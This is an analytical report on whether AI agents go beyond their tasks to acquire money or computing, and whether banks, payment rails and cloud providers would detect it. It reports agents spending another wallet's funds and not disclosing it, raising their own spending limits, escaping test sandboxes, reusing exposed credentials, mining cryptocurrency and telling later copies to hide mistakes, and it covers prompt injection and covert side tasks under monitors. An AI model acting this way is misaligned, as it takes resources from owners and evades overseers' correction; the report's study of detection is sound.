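The owner may also be the most useful person for an agent to persuade, since the owner can raise a spending limit, connect another account or approve a payment. The agent could make the request openly and hide only its reason for asking. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that a higher limit would save the owner from approving so many small purchases. Many owners would have nobody else to ask whether this was a good idea, because they go to the agent for such advice.

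## Whether agents go beyond what they were given

An agent that can earn money, or persuade its owner to raise a spending limit, may still do little harm if it follows its instructions. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, but in nearly every public case they were trying to finish a job somebody had given them, which falls short of gathering money for a purpose of their own.

### Why the money moved

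Suppose the woman with the electricity bill later finds $100 missing from her savings. The agent may have taken it because her checking account was short. It may have read an email from a fraudster posing as the electricity company and sent the money where the email said to. This is called prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in material the agent reads. Or the agent may have taken the money for an aim unrelated to the bill.

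Clearer instructions might stop an agent that was only covering a shortfall, and better screening of incoming mail might stop one that falls for fraud. Neither would do much to stop an agent pursuing its own aim. Researchers can tell these cases apart by repeating the task with one thing changed, or by watching what the agent does next.

| What researchers change or check | Overstepping to finish the task | Tricked by an outsider | Gathering resources for its own aim |
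|---|---|---|---|
| Put enough money in the checking account | The agent leaves the savings alone | It still sends the money | It still takes money when it can |
| Remove the outsider's message | No change | It leaves the savings alone | No change |
| See where the money went | To something the task needed | To the outsider | Somewhere the agent can use it later |
| Leave the agent running after the task | It does nothing more | It does nothing more unless another message arrives | It keeps, uses or adds to the money |

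An owner can't rerun a real payment, such as her electricity bill, to test why an agent made it, so she has to rely on where the money went and any record the agent left of its reasoning. Secrecy is weaker evidence of a hidden agenda than it seems, because an agent might hide a shortcut to get credit for the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda, and reports behaviour consistent with it in controlled tests of leading models. The other agenda is the part of that definition that matters for resource acquisition, and a hidden mistake doesn't show that an agent has one.

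Agents may be getting harder to trick. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser, 2.64% of attacks succeeded, and none did with an extra safeguard switched on. Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 were against older models that take over when Fable's safety filters are triggered. A tricked agent isn't gathering anything for itself, but the attacker could be an agent that is. An agent with an inbox could ask other people's agents for money as easily as it could ask the people themselves.

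### The wallet incident of 26 June

In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish reports on misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developers didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the first six. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 by mid-October. One of the reports concerns an agent that spent funds nobody had given it.

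On 26 June, an internal OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for crypto trading. The job included putting programs on a test version of the Ethereum network, which charges a fee in test tokens that have no value outside testing. OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from any wallet it might find. The model searched for a funded wallet anyway, found somebody else's with enough tokens, and used it to pay the fee. It then reported that it had completed the task but did not say whose funds it had used. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

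The model had considered whether it had permission. In its reasoning log, it judged the spending acceptable because the means of access was public and the tokens were worthless. Forlini quotes it describing the funds as "effectively abandoned". The Block quotes OpenAI's conclusion that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm when it lacks the account holder's permission.

The model was roughly right about harm here, since nobody lost real money. It might have stopped if the tokens had been worth something. But it also reasoned that anyone could steal the funds at any time, which would be just as true of real money in a badly protected wallet. An agent with a household's bank login could find a similar excuse, for example that the savings had sat untouched for two years.

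The model spent the tokens on a fee that the task required, so it seems to have overstepped in order to finish the task. The omission is harder to interpret. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes the model as hiding the act, but OpenAI, in the passage quoted there, says only that the model "did not disclose" it. A model could leave the source of a worthless token out of a summary as a minor detail, but this one had just debated whether it was allowed to use the wallet, so it had good reason to think its user would want to know.

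The three-month delay is the most worrying part for anyone who delegates an account. OpenAI employs people to look for such behaviour and could read the model's reasoning, while most owners would see only the agent's summary and, if they checked, a bank statement. The statement would show any payment from the owner's account, though, whereas the tokens did not go missing from an account belonging to OpenAI.

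OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity. These changes should make a repeat less likely inside the company. They don't apply to customers' agents, which need the internet to do their work.

### How often agents overstep

*I-HITL*, an October study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of ten models raised their own spending limit in at least one of 20 runs with no attacker present (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026).

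Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 gives what looks like a far lower figure. The model worked around a restriction, or overstated what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and it did so to finish the user's task. It tried to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off in under 0.001%.

The two results are compatible. Most ordinary work never brings an agent up against a limit, whereas an experiment can make sure that every run does. They also count different things, since one counts models that overstepped at least once and the other counts single outputs. A long task can take hundreds of outputs. If a model oversteps in one output in 10,000, and each output carries the same independent chance, then over a task of 200 outputs:

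P(at least one overstep) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A million such tasks would then include about 20,000 in which the agent overstepped. The true number could be much lower, because Anthropic gives 0.01% as a ceiling and the incidents probably cluster in the few tasks where something blocks the agent. It could also be higher, because the count includes only what the monitoring caught. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 carry out covert side tasks under a monitor, the model scored 22% on one benchmark, a new high, and 25% on another, down from 29% for an earlier model.

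Vague instructions seem to contribute to agents going beyond what they were given. OpenAI describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into a simulated network. In one, it used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed, and it also opened accounts with outside internet services. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

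This is partly reassuring because instructions are easy to improve. But owners rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, and the woman with the electricity bill never thought to mention her savings. The accounts GPT-5.6 Sol opened are also a small example of resource acquisition, although it opened them for use in the test.

Some newer models overstep more than their predecessors, and others less. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 respected explicit constraints more often than Mythos 5 and tried less often to reach resources outside its sandbox. However, it was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which a fraudster could exploit.

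All these figures concern agents that had a task. As for models without one, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. That finding covers only replication and predates every model in this comparison.

### From finishing a task to gathering for its own sake

Some people see these incidents as early signs of agents that accumulate resources. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise that failed to start because of a fault. The model "gathered more resources", in OpenAI's words, and used them to get the answer another way. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* reports that OpenAI considered this harmless but linked it to instrumental convergence, the idea that resources help with almost any goal. thezvi says later OpenAI models use early forms of instrumental convergence to complete their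 tasks when their instructions are in the way.

On this view, the agent that paid a fee from a stranger's wallet did most of what an agent would do to gather resources. It noticed that it lacked something, found a source and discounted the owner's objection. It stopped at one fee because its task needed only one, so it might take more on a longer task.

Training could make agents more likely to go beyond what they were given. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a research model bypassed the access controls on a government website to download 24 years of hospital data. The automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the bypass.

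Anthropic found something similar when it audited the simulated environments in which it trains models to use computers. About half rewarded some form of hacking or left an opening for it. Some had rewarded models for guessing credentials, and Mythos 5.1 went on to guess them in other settings too. Anthropic has temporarily removed the faulty environments. It had missed the openings because older models couldn't find them. That also casts some doubt on its February review, in which an older model rated every environment it managed to score as unlikely to encourage power-seeking. The review checked for a different fault, but a model may be a poor judge of what a more capable successor could learn.

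Resources can also outlast the task an agent wanted them for. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model in a separate test found access material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator rights. These were break-ins, but an agent with delegated access could similarly leave behind a funded wallet or a running server. Access could then build up from one agent to the next even if none of them meant to accumulate anything.

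During reinforcement learning, an agent affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba went outside its sandbox unprompted and began using processors to mine cryptocurrency. This is harder to explain by the task than the earlier cases, because few training tasks require making money. However, the agent may have learned the behaviour from examples of people mining with spare processors, and mining alone doesn't show that it had a plan for the coins.

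Others think the comparison with accumulation is misleading. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face incident had cheated to do what it was asked and had not gone rogue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, told Fortune (2026) that people worry about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another, but that he saw no sign of that in the incident.

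Training that rewards cheating may discourage agents from accumulating resources. A model rewarded for finishing a task gains nothing from money left over at the end, and collecting it takes time. Such training would produce an agent that takes shortcuts and so avoids the extra work of putting money aside. This argument is persuasive for short tasks with a clear end, but weaker for tasks such as running a shop, where the agent is scored on money.

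Another argument against systematic power-seeking is that developers haven't found it. METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect systematic power-seeking. METR published this assessment on 26 June, the same day that a model from the same family spent the test tokens, which OpenAI took three months to notice. The delay doesn't refute the argument, because METR was relying partly on OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, and this model was in training. But it does show that the argument holds only where someone is monitoring the model. A power-seeking model might also be more careful than one that cheats openly.

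In OpenAI's first six reports, the behavior closest to a model pursuing its own aim came from an unreleased model in the Astra family. While writing summaries to keep its place in a coding task, it inserted a passage saying that it was free and didn't answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. According to ABP Live's *OpenAI Model Goes Rogue, Tells Future Self To Ignore Humans And Rules*, the model didn't act on the passage in the case OpenAI described, and the text later disappeared. The passage included no plan to obtain anything, and a model can produce such text by imitating what people have written about AI. In another of the reports, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol told their later selves to conceal mistakes, which would help a model whose only aim was to make its work look complete.

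The case against continuity is better supported than the case for it, because the known oversteps mostly end when the task does. But that case depends on tasks having an end. If an owner tells an agent to build up a business for a year, more money will always help it meet that goal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. For most of that year, an agent overstepping for the business would look much like one accumulating resources for itself, and the difference might appear only when the owner told it to stop and hand everything back.

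## Whether banks and payment firms would notice

A bank records every payment an agent makes from an account, but it usually has no record of what the owner asked for. Speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could check what shoppers had delegated to agents, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The payment rail affects what else a bank or payment firm could notice. Suppose the woman with the $180 electricity bill asks her agent to pay it, and the agent also spends $100 of her money on something for itself.

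### The same $100 on three rails

**Card token.** The bank that issued her card checked her identity when she applied. She adds the card to a wallet such as Link, which gives the agent a token instead of the card number. She also tells the agent what it may buy. A spending policy can record part of that instruction, such as a limit of $200 per purchase, and a signed mandate can record the rest. Google announced a standard for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The user signs either a description of what the agent may buy or an exact basket and price, using a cryptographic key. Firms that handle the payment can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the terms.

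At the checkout, the shop sends the token and the amount through the card network to her bank. The bank checks that the token is valid and that she has enough credit, and its fraud software scores how unusual the purchase is for her. The bank then approves or declines the purchase within seconds. The shop usually gets its money a day or more later, and she can still dispute the charge after the shop has been paid.

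A card pays merchants, so the agent can't use the token to send $100 to its own wallet, but it could buy $100 of computing power. That purchase wouldn't match her mandate if it named only the electricity company, but if it allowed "anything useful under $200", the bank would have no reason to object.

**Bank transfer.** The agent logs in with her password. The bank checks the password and the device, including whether she has used that device before and where it is. The agent then enters a payee and an amount. Transaction monitoring compares the payment with her history and with known patterns of crime. Sanctions screening compares the names with government lists of people and organisations that US firms may not deal with. If neither check flags the payment, the two banks settle it through a clearing system. An instant payment arrives within seconds, and the sender generally can't take it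 back.

A bank transfer goes to another account, not to a blockchain address, so the agent would need a company such as an exchange to turn the $100 into crypto. The money would then pass through a second firm, with its own identity check, monitoring and a named customer, before it reached a wallet that only the agent controls.

If the bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. These reports help investigators connect events at different banks, but they don't stop a payment. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer, although it can still ask her about the payment.

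If a company holds the wallet used for a stablecoin payment, it has normally checked the user's identity, and it can apply the spending policy and screen the receiving address before it signs the transaction. The blockchain checks little more than whether the signature is valid and the wallet holds enough tokens. The payment settles in seconds or minutes. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* warns that such payment systems may lack the chargeback protections that card users have.

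A self-custodial wallet doesn't involve even that company. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects experiments with agents to come first in decentralised finance for this reason, but doesn't consider it safer. The ledger publicly records each transfer, so investigators can follow the tokens later, though it shows addresses rather than names.

| Control | Signal | Question it helps answer | If the agent takes $100 for itself |
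|---|---|---|---|
| KYC check | Identity documents and personal details | Who is the customer? | She is who she claims to be |
| Login and device checks | Password, device, location | Is this the customer? | May show that software is at work, but she gave it the password |
| Spending policy | Amount, payee, time, type of purchase | Is the payment within the limits? | Stops it only if it breaks a limit |
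| Signed mandate | The user's signature and terms | Did she approve this purchase? | Shows a mismatch if the terms are specific |
| Transaction monitoring | Payment history, known patterns of crime | Does this look like fraud or money laundering? | May flag an unusual payee |
| Suspicious-activity report | The bank's findings about a payment | Should investigators look at this? | Needs some reason to suspect a crime |
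| Sanctions screening | Names and addresses on official lists | May the firm deal with this party? | Finds nothing if the recipient is an ordinary company |

### Real customers with lawful money

Most of these controls exist to find impostors and criminal money. In this case the customer is real, she agreed to the access, the $100 came from her wages, and the recipient may be a respectable cloud company. Only the spending policy and the mandate indicate what she wanted, and a shared bank login comes with neither. Gong argues that checking whether a person or account was authorised is no longer enough, because each important step must also stay within the principal's mandate.

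Transaction monitoring could still help, because it flags unusual payments whatever the motive. A household's first transfer to a crypto exchange might well trigger a hold. But an account that an agent runs has a less regular payment pattern, since the agent may legitimately pay new firms every week, even in the middle of the night.

Banks have long faced a similar problem with scams in which a fraudster persuades a customer to send money. In those scams too, the login is genuine and the money is lawful. Banks catch some of them by asking the customer about the payment, but a victim who believes the fraudster will vouch for it. The woman whose agent took $100 would say she knew nothing about the transfer. Asking the customer could therefore work better here than it does against scams, provided that she answers and not her agent.

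A mandate would spare her the question, but it protects only payments that somebody checks against it. The limits also have to be kept where the agent can't change them, since most models in the Cornell Tech and Yale experiment raised their own spending limit at least once.

### Ten accounts in a million

Even a good alarm would struggle if misbehaving agents were rare. Suppose agents run one million accounts, and ten of those agents misdirect their owners' money. An alarm catches 95% of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

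True alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

False alerts = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The bank gets about 10,000 false alerts for nine or ten true ones, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has roughly a one in 1,050 chance of finding a misdirected account.

At 15 minutes an alert, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If each of the ten agents had taken $100, the total loss would be $1,000. A bank that cared only about losses would have good reason to make the alarm less sensitive, even if it then missed some of the ten. People who worry about agents acquiring resources care more about what an agent could do with the $100 later, and the bank's accounts don't include that harm.

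| What changes | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The alarm catches all ten | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The alarm wrongly flags 0.01%, not 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 agents misdirect money, not ten | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Cutting false alerts helps a great deal, even though catching the last half an account makes almost no difference. This is a strong argument for specific mandates, because software can check whether a payee is on a signed list without guessing, so an honest agent should seldom trigger an alert. False alerts would be more common if owners wrote mandates so narrow that ordinary errands often broke them.

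The same alarm works much better when a fault is common. If a bad update made 1% of agents misdirect money, about half the alerts would be correct, and the bank would soon notice the problem. Ten scattered cases would be much harder to see. But if those agents were built on the same model, they might favour the same suppliers or recipients, and a card network that handles many banks' payments might see a connection that no single bank could.

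### What banks noticed in October 2026

Banks noticed agents in customers' accounts in October 2026, but the public evidence does not clearly show what the agents were doing. JPMorgan, Charles Schwab and Citigroup had announced or confirmed restrictions by 16 October. On 22 October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major US banks were detecting outside agents inside customer accounts. Some had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions.

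Mills relied largely on anonymous sources, who said that customers had generally given the agent their login, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act on their own. Executives called the situation horrifying. Many banks couldn't tell whether an agent was doing what the user wanted. Banks were planning how to quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access to them after a serious incident.

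Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup were restricting them. Mills also listed Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, although it still lets customers use agents.

Reuters followed the same day with *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, by Nair, Basil and colleagues, in which two people familiar with the situation confirmed that major banks were blocking agents from making transactions inside accounts. They didn't independently confirm that agents had acted against instructions, a claim that International Business Times UK points out came from Axios alone. A person in the banking industry told Reuters that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using shared logins, but can't deem those transactions unauthorised if the customer shared the login.

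This sounds more confident than what bankers told Axios, but both can be true. A bank may recognise that software is using an account without knowing who wanted the payment. The banker's "typically" also applies only to the agents that banks catch, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they miss.

In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave an example of unapproved behaviour: an AI called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. That agent may have been overzealous in pursuing a task, and a phone call obtains no money by itself. Mills added that the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts, and were largely following users' instructions without the banks' permission.

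Morgan Stanley disputed part of the story. A spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and the bank gave CBS a similar denial covering any unauthorised agent activity. The denial is consistent with the bank's restrictions, since a bank can block agents as a precaution without having seen one misbehave. But it is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because a misbehaving agent with a valid login may be hard to recognise.

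David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected on X that the Axios story confused agents that users had authorised, such as Muse, Instinct and Grokbot, with rogue agents whose activity could amount to a cyberattack. Most of what Axios described seemed to him to be customers sharing their logins, which might break a bank's terms but was not an attack. He wanted banks to support authorised agents, and suggested read-only access for banks that wanted to limit them. He also said that full access with a customer's login was a different category of risk and needed care.

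He was right that using a shared password isn't a break-in, but an authorised agent can still do something its user doesn't want. The agent that takes $100 from the woman's savings doesn't fit neatly into either of his groups.

Axios gave no number of affected accounts, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports that the activity had cost customers money. The lack of reports makes large thefts by agents in these accounts unlikely, since customers tend to complain when their savings disappear. It is weaker evidence against small payments, which customers might mistake for their own.

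### The split over cards

Mint reports that Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup have restricted agents in deposit accounts but let them shop with the banks' cards when customers enable it. JPMorgan, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, is more sceptical. It has been blocking agents when customers give them their card details, and has been slow to adopt the card tokens made for agents. Executives at other large banks think that detecting and blocking the agents would be difficult or impossible.

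Credit cards are in some ways safer than deposit accounts for experimenting with agents, because purchases are capped by a credit limit and go to merchants, and customers can dispute them. Banks also have a commercial reason to prefer cards. They earn fees when an agent shops with their card, but an agent with access to a deposit account might move the savings to a competitor.

Some payment executives already see more returns and more fraud with agents' purchases than with people's. In one kind of fraud, an agent buys from a fake online shop that never delivers. Better checks on shops would help prevent this, but they wouldn't reveal an agent that bought from a real shop for its own purposes.

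The split also affects which firm has the useful records. Link's one-time virtual cards work with Chase cards too, but the bank that issued the customer's real card may then know less about the purchase than Stripe, which owns Link. Merchants complain that the virtual cards count as commercial cards and cost them more in fees.

Banks would find it easier to notice a problem if agents identified themselves. Walmart plans to accept agents and distinguish their purchases from the ones customers make themselves. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to National Law Review. With that information, banks could compare an agent's payments with those of other agents rather than with the customer's past habits. They still wouldn't know what the customer had asked for unless a mandate came with the payment.

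### What US bank examiners look for

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order from October. Under the framework, a system's risk depends on what it is allowed to do and what could go wrong, not on how clever it is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

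The examples place an "autonomous payment agent" in the highest of four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists the features of that tier:

- the system acts directly;
- people can reverse its actions only with difficulty or not at all;
- the effect on customers or finances is large;
- the system is at least partly autonomous.

Software that releases fraud holds is in the same tier, and software that decides how to handle money-laundering alerts is one tier down. A bank that used AI to work through its 10,000 false alerts could therefore expect examiners to look at that AI too.

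One part of the framework comes close to addressing agents with their own aims. Examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. By that standard, it would be a control failure if a bank's own payment agent moved money from savings without permission, even just to pay the electricity bill. Crowell & Moring therefore suggest that banks consider whether they can compare an agent's logs with what it was permitted to do.

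The framework mainly covers AI that banks use themselves. It treats customers' agents as a separate group outside the bank's control. Crowell & Moring advise banks to work out how they would identify those agents, limit their transactions and revoke their access. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

### Who bears the loss

Liability affects detection because the party that pays for a loss has the most reason to look for it. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). This doesn't apply if the consumer gave that person the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers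 are no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start transfers (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau). This seems to include a banking password.

If the agent moves $100 from the woman's savings to pay her electricity bill, she benefits, so the transfer isn't unauthorised under this definition. If it takes the $100 for itself, she gets no benefit and never agreed to the payment. But because she gave the agent her password, the exception might make her bear such losses until she tells the bank to stop accepting its transfers.

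However, the exception refers to a "person", and it is unclear how that applies to software. A court might decide that she gave the password to the company that runs the agent. If the exception didn't apply, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* would limit what she could lose, and the bank could hold her liable only if it had given her the required disclosures. Crowell & Moring conclude that giving an agent access doesn't settle the matter, which also depends on her instructions, the method of access and the company operating the agent. Federal law also restricts how far a contract can waive her protections.

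Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Chase, Citi and Ally warned customers in November about losses from agents' mistakes, and that the retailer Target now classes agents' purchases as authorised by the customer. Such warnings don't automatically override federal protections. To the extent that companies can enforce such terms, customers have more reason to check their statements and banks have less reason to pay for better detection.

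At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This could help detection, because the provider may be able to see both the instruction and what the agent did. Credit and debit cards also give users different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

### What stablecoin issuers must do

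The rules for stablecoins are newer and still incomplete. The GENIUS Act of 2025 restricts who may issue payment stablecoins in the United States. The OCC finished its main rule under the act on 21 October 2026. The rule applies from 18 January 2027 and covers areas including reserves, redemption and capital (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026). The money-laundering, sanctions and customer-identification rules were still proposals in early November.

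The proposal that matters most for noticing an agent is *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), from FinCEN and OFAC (the Treasury office that administers sanctions). According to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), issuers would have to check customers and report suspicious activity only in their own dealings, such as when someone buys new tokens from them or redeems old ones. They wouldn't have to monitor transfers between other holders, according to Sidley.

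Issuers would, however, need the technical ability to block or freeze tokens wherever they were, and would have to obey lawful orders such as a seizure warrant. If the agent sent $100 in stablecoins from the woman's wallet to its own, the issuer could freeze the tokens but would have no duty to look for the transfer. She or an investigator would probably have to find it first and persuade a court or agency to act, which seems unlikely for $100.

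She might also have fewer rights than a bank customer. Some commenters on the OCC's rule wanted it to apply the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, to stablecoin issuers. Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) reports that the OCC considered the question outside the rule's scope and left it open.

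## Whether cloud providers and identity checks would notice

When an agent rents a computer, the bank sees only a payment to a cloud provider. The provider has much more detail, including when each machine started and which key was used to order it, but it usually doesn't know why anyone wanted the machine.

Suppose a small software company gives an agent a key to its cloud account and asks it to test a new version of the company's website. The agent starts one machine for the tests and a second, which the tests don't need, to run a copy of itself.

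### Two machines on one bill

An agent using a company's existing cloud account doesn't go through the sign-up checks, so the provider still has on file the company's name, its email address and a payment card that has worked for years.

When the agent orders a machine, the provider's software checks that the key is genuine, that it allows its holder to start machines, and that the company is within its quota, a cap on how much an account can run at once. Both machines pass these checks. A quota limits how far an agent could expand, but it doesn't restrict what the machines are used for.

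The cloud provider typically records each order for a machine in an activity log, with the key used, the time and the type of machine. If the agent has its own key, the company can separate the agent's orders from its engineers'. If the agent uses an engineer's key, the agent's orders and the engineer's orders both appear under the engineer's name.

Billing alerts come later. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a tool that learns a customer's usual spending and flags departures from it. In November 2025, AWS (2025) sped up the alerts by comparing each rolling 24-hour period with the same hours on earlier days. According to AWS, the tool still runs about three times a day and relies on billing data that can be a day old. AWS explains elsewhere that the tool also needs at least ten days of spending history to detect unusual spending. A small machine costs only a few dollars a day, so these delays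 add little to the bill, but an agent can do a lot of work in a day.

The extra machine is easier to notice if the company normally spends little on cloud services. If the machine costs $12 a day and the company normally spends $20 a day, its bill rises by 60%. If the company normally spends $5,000 a day, the bill rises by 0.24%, which nobody would notice among the ordinary ups and downs. A large company can give the agent a separate account within its own. AWS lets customers monitor each account separately, so the $12 would stand out against the agent's usual spending.

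Google Cloud lists stolen keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing among the problems it watches for, and it notifies the customers affected. The Alibaba-affiliated agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its training was doing something on that list. A copy of an agent might only send requests to a language model and write files, which aren't on the list and which many paying customers' software also does.

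*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that when people use large amounts of computing to misuse AI, for example to find weaknesses in software, their use may not be exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice, or may not stay so. One small machine running one agent would be much harder to pick out.

A provider that becomes suspicious has good reason to be careful. Google suspends a customer's project only as a last resort, when the platform or the customer's finances are at serious risk, according to SecurityBrief UK. In a forum post, *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, a customer who runs an app for live events describes losing access to everything, including the logs. The customer says no mining took place. The account is unconfirmed, but a wrongful shutdown like that could cost a business far more than an extra machine would.

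Providers therefore leave many decisions to the customer. Google Cloud delivers its abuse notices as log entries, and a customer can set up software that shuts down a machine when a notice arrives. This helps against a misbehaving agent only if the notices reach someone other than the agent. A small company that has handed its whole cloud account to an agent may have nobody else reading them.

### Needed and extra computing

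Providers could measure each customer's use of computing power more precisely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate it from billing records and usage data:

computing used = peak operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds active × number of chips

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for a day, would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Providers would report each customer's total to the US government or an auditor twice a year. These reports make sense for export controls, which a foreign company might try to get round by renting enough chips. They are much less useful for finding the extra machine, because the total is the same whether the chip ran tests the company wanted or a copy of the agent.

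The proposal would probably also need providers to share information, since a customer could split its work among several of them. Sharing could also help them notice an agent with copies at several providers, if they could link the accounts.

Whether computing is "extra" depends on the task, and the company knows the task.

| Question about a machine | What the provider can usually tell | What the company can find out |
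|---|---|---|
| Did a job need it? | Little, unless the company labels its machines | What it asked the agent to do, and whether one machine was enough |
| Is it still running after the job? | That it is running | When the job ended |
| What is it doing? | How busy it is and how much data it sends | Which programs are on it |
| Where does it send data? | The network addresses | Whether they belong to anyone the company deals with |
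| Who can control it? | Which keys and identities have access | Whether it recognises them |

The provider could learn more by examining the programs on the machine, but customers pay partly for privacy, and many would leave a provider that read their files. The provider also earns money from the extra machine, so it has less reason to investigate. The company paying for the machine has both the right to examine it and a financial reason to do so.

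The company still may not investigate a machine it can't explain. Engineers often forget to shut machines down after a project, so an unexplained one is far more likely to be a leftover than a sign of an agent with its own aims. The company doesn't need to tell the two apart if, when each job ends, it lists everything the agent created and shuts down whatever nobody can explain. This is much harder with 10,000 machines than with ten, particularly if some agents work on jobs that never end.

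But a cloud provider, like a card network, can compare customers, so it might notice if the same unexplained program appeared in 500 companies' accounts on the same day.

### What an approved purchase can do

The company could require an engineer to approve every machine. The engineer would approve a request for a small server at $12 a day, because that seems reasonable for testing a website. But the price and size don't show what the server will be able to do inside the company's account.

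A cloud server can have its own identity, with permissions that any program on the server can use. Changing the identity wouldn't change the server's price of $12 a day, but it might let a program that could only read the website's test files open the customer database, create new keys or start more servers.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a purchase can pass every check and still give an agent more access than it was allowed. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The price is within budget, the payment goes to the right seller and the seller delivers a machine, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks.

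Some acquisitions involve no net spending. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent with permission to run one helper signs up for four free ones. It spends nothing, so no budget stops it. In a third, an agent buys a service and the company's accounts show that the money was refunded, but the credential that came with the service still works.

Zhu and Wang constructed these cases to make a logical point, so they aren't evidence that agents do this. In their documentation, however, cloud providers treat a mismatch between a machine and its permissions as an ordinary hazard. AWS calls a machine's identity a role, and it requires one permission to start a machine and another, iam:PassRole, to give the machine a role. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* recommends naming the specific roles a user may attach, because a wildcard in that setting covers every role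 in the account. On its security blog, AWS adds that customers should make sure the roles a user can attach don't have more permissions than the user already has. Without that precaution, a company could give an agent limited permissions and still let it start a machine with broad ones.

For most AWS services, the customer passes the role only once, during setup, and the service can use it afterward, according to AWS. An engineer who approves the setup is in effect approving everything the service later does with that role.

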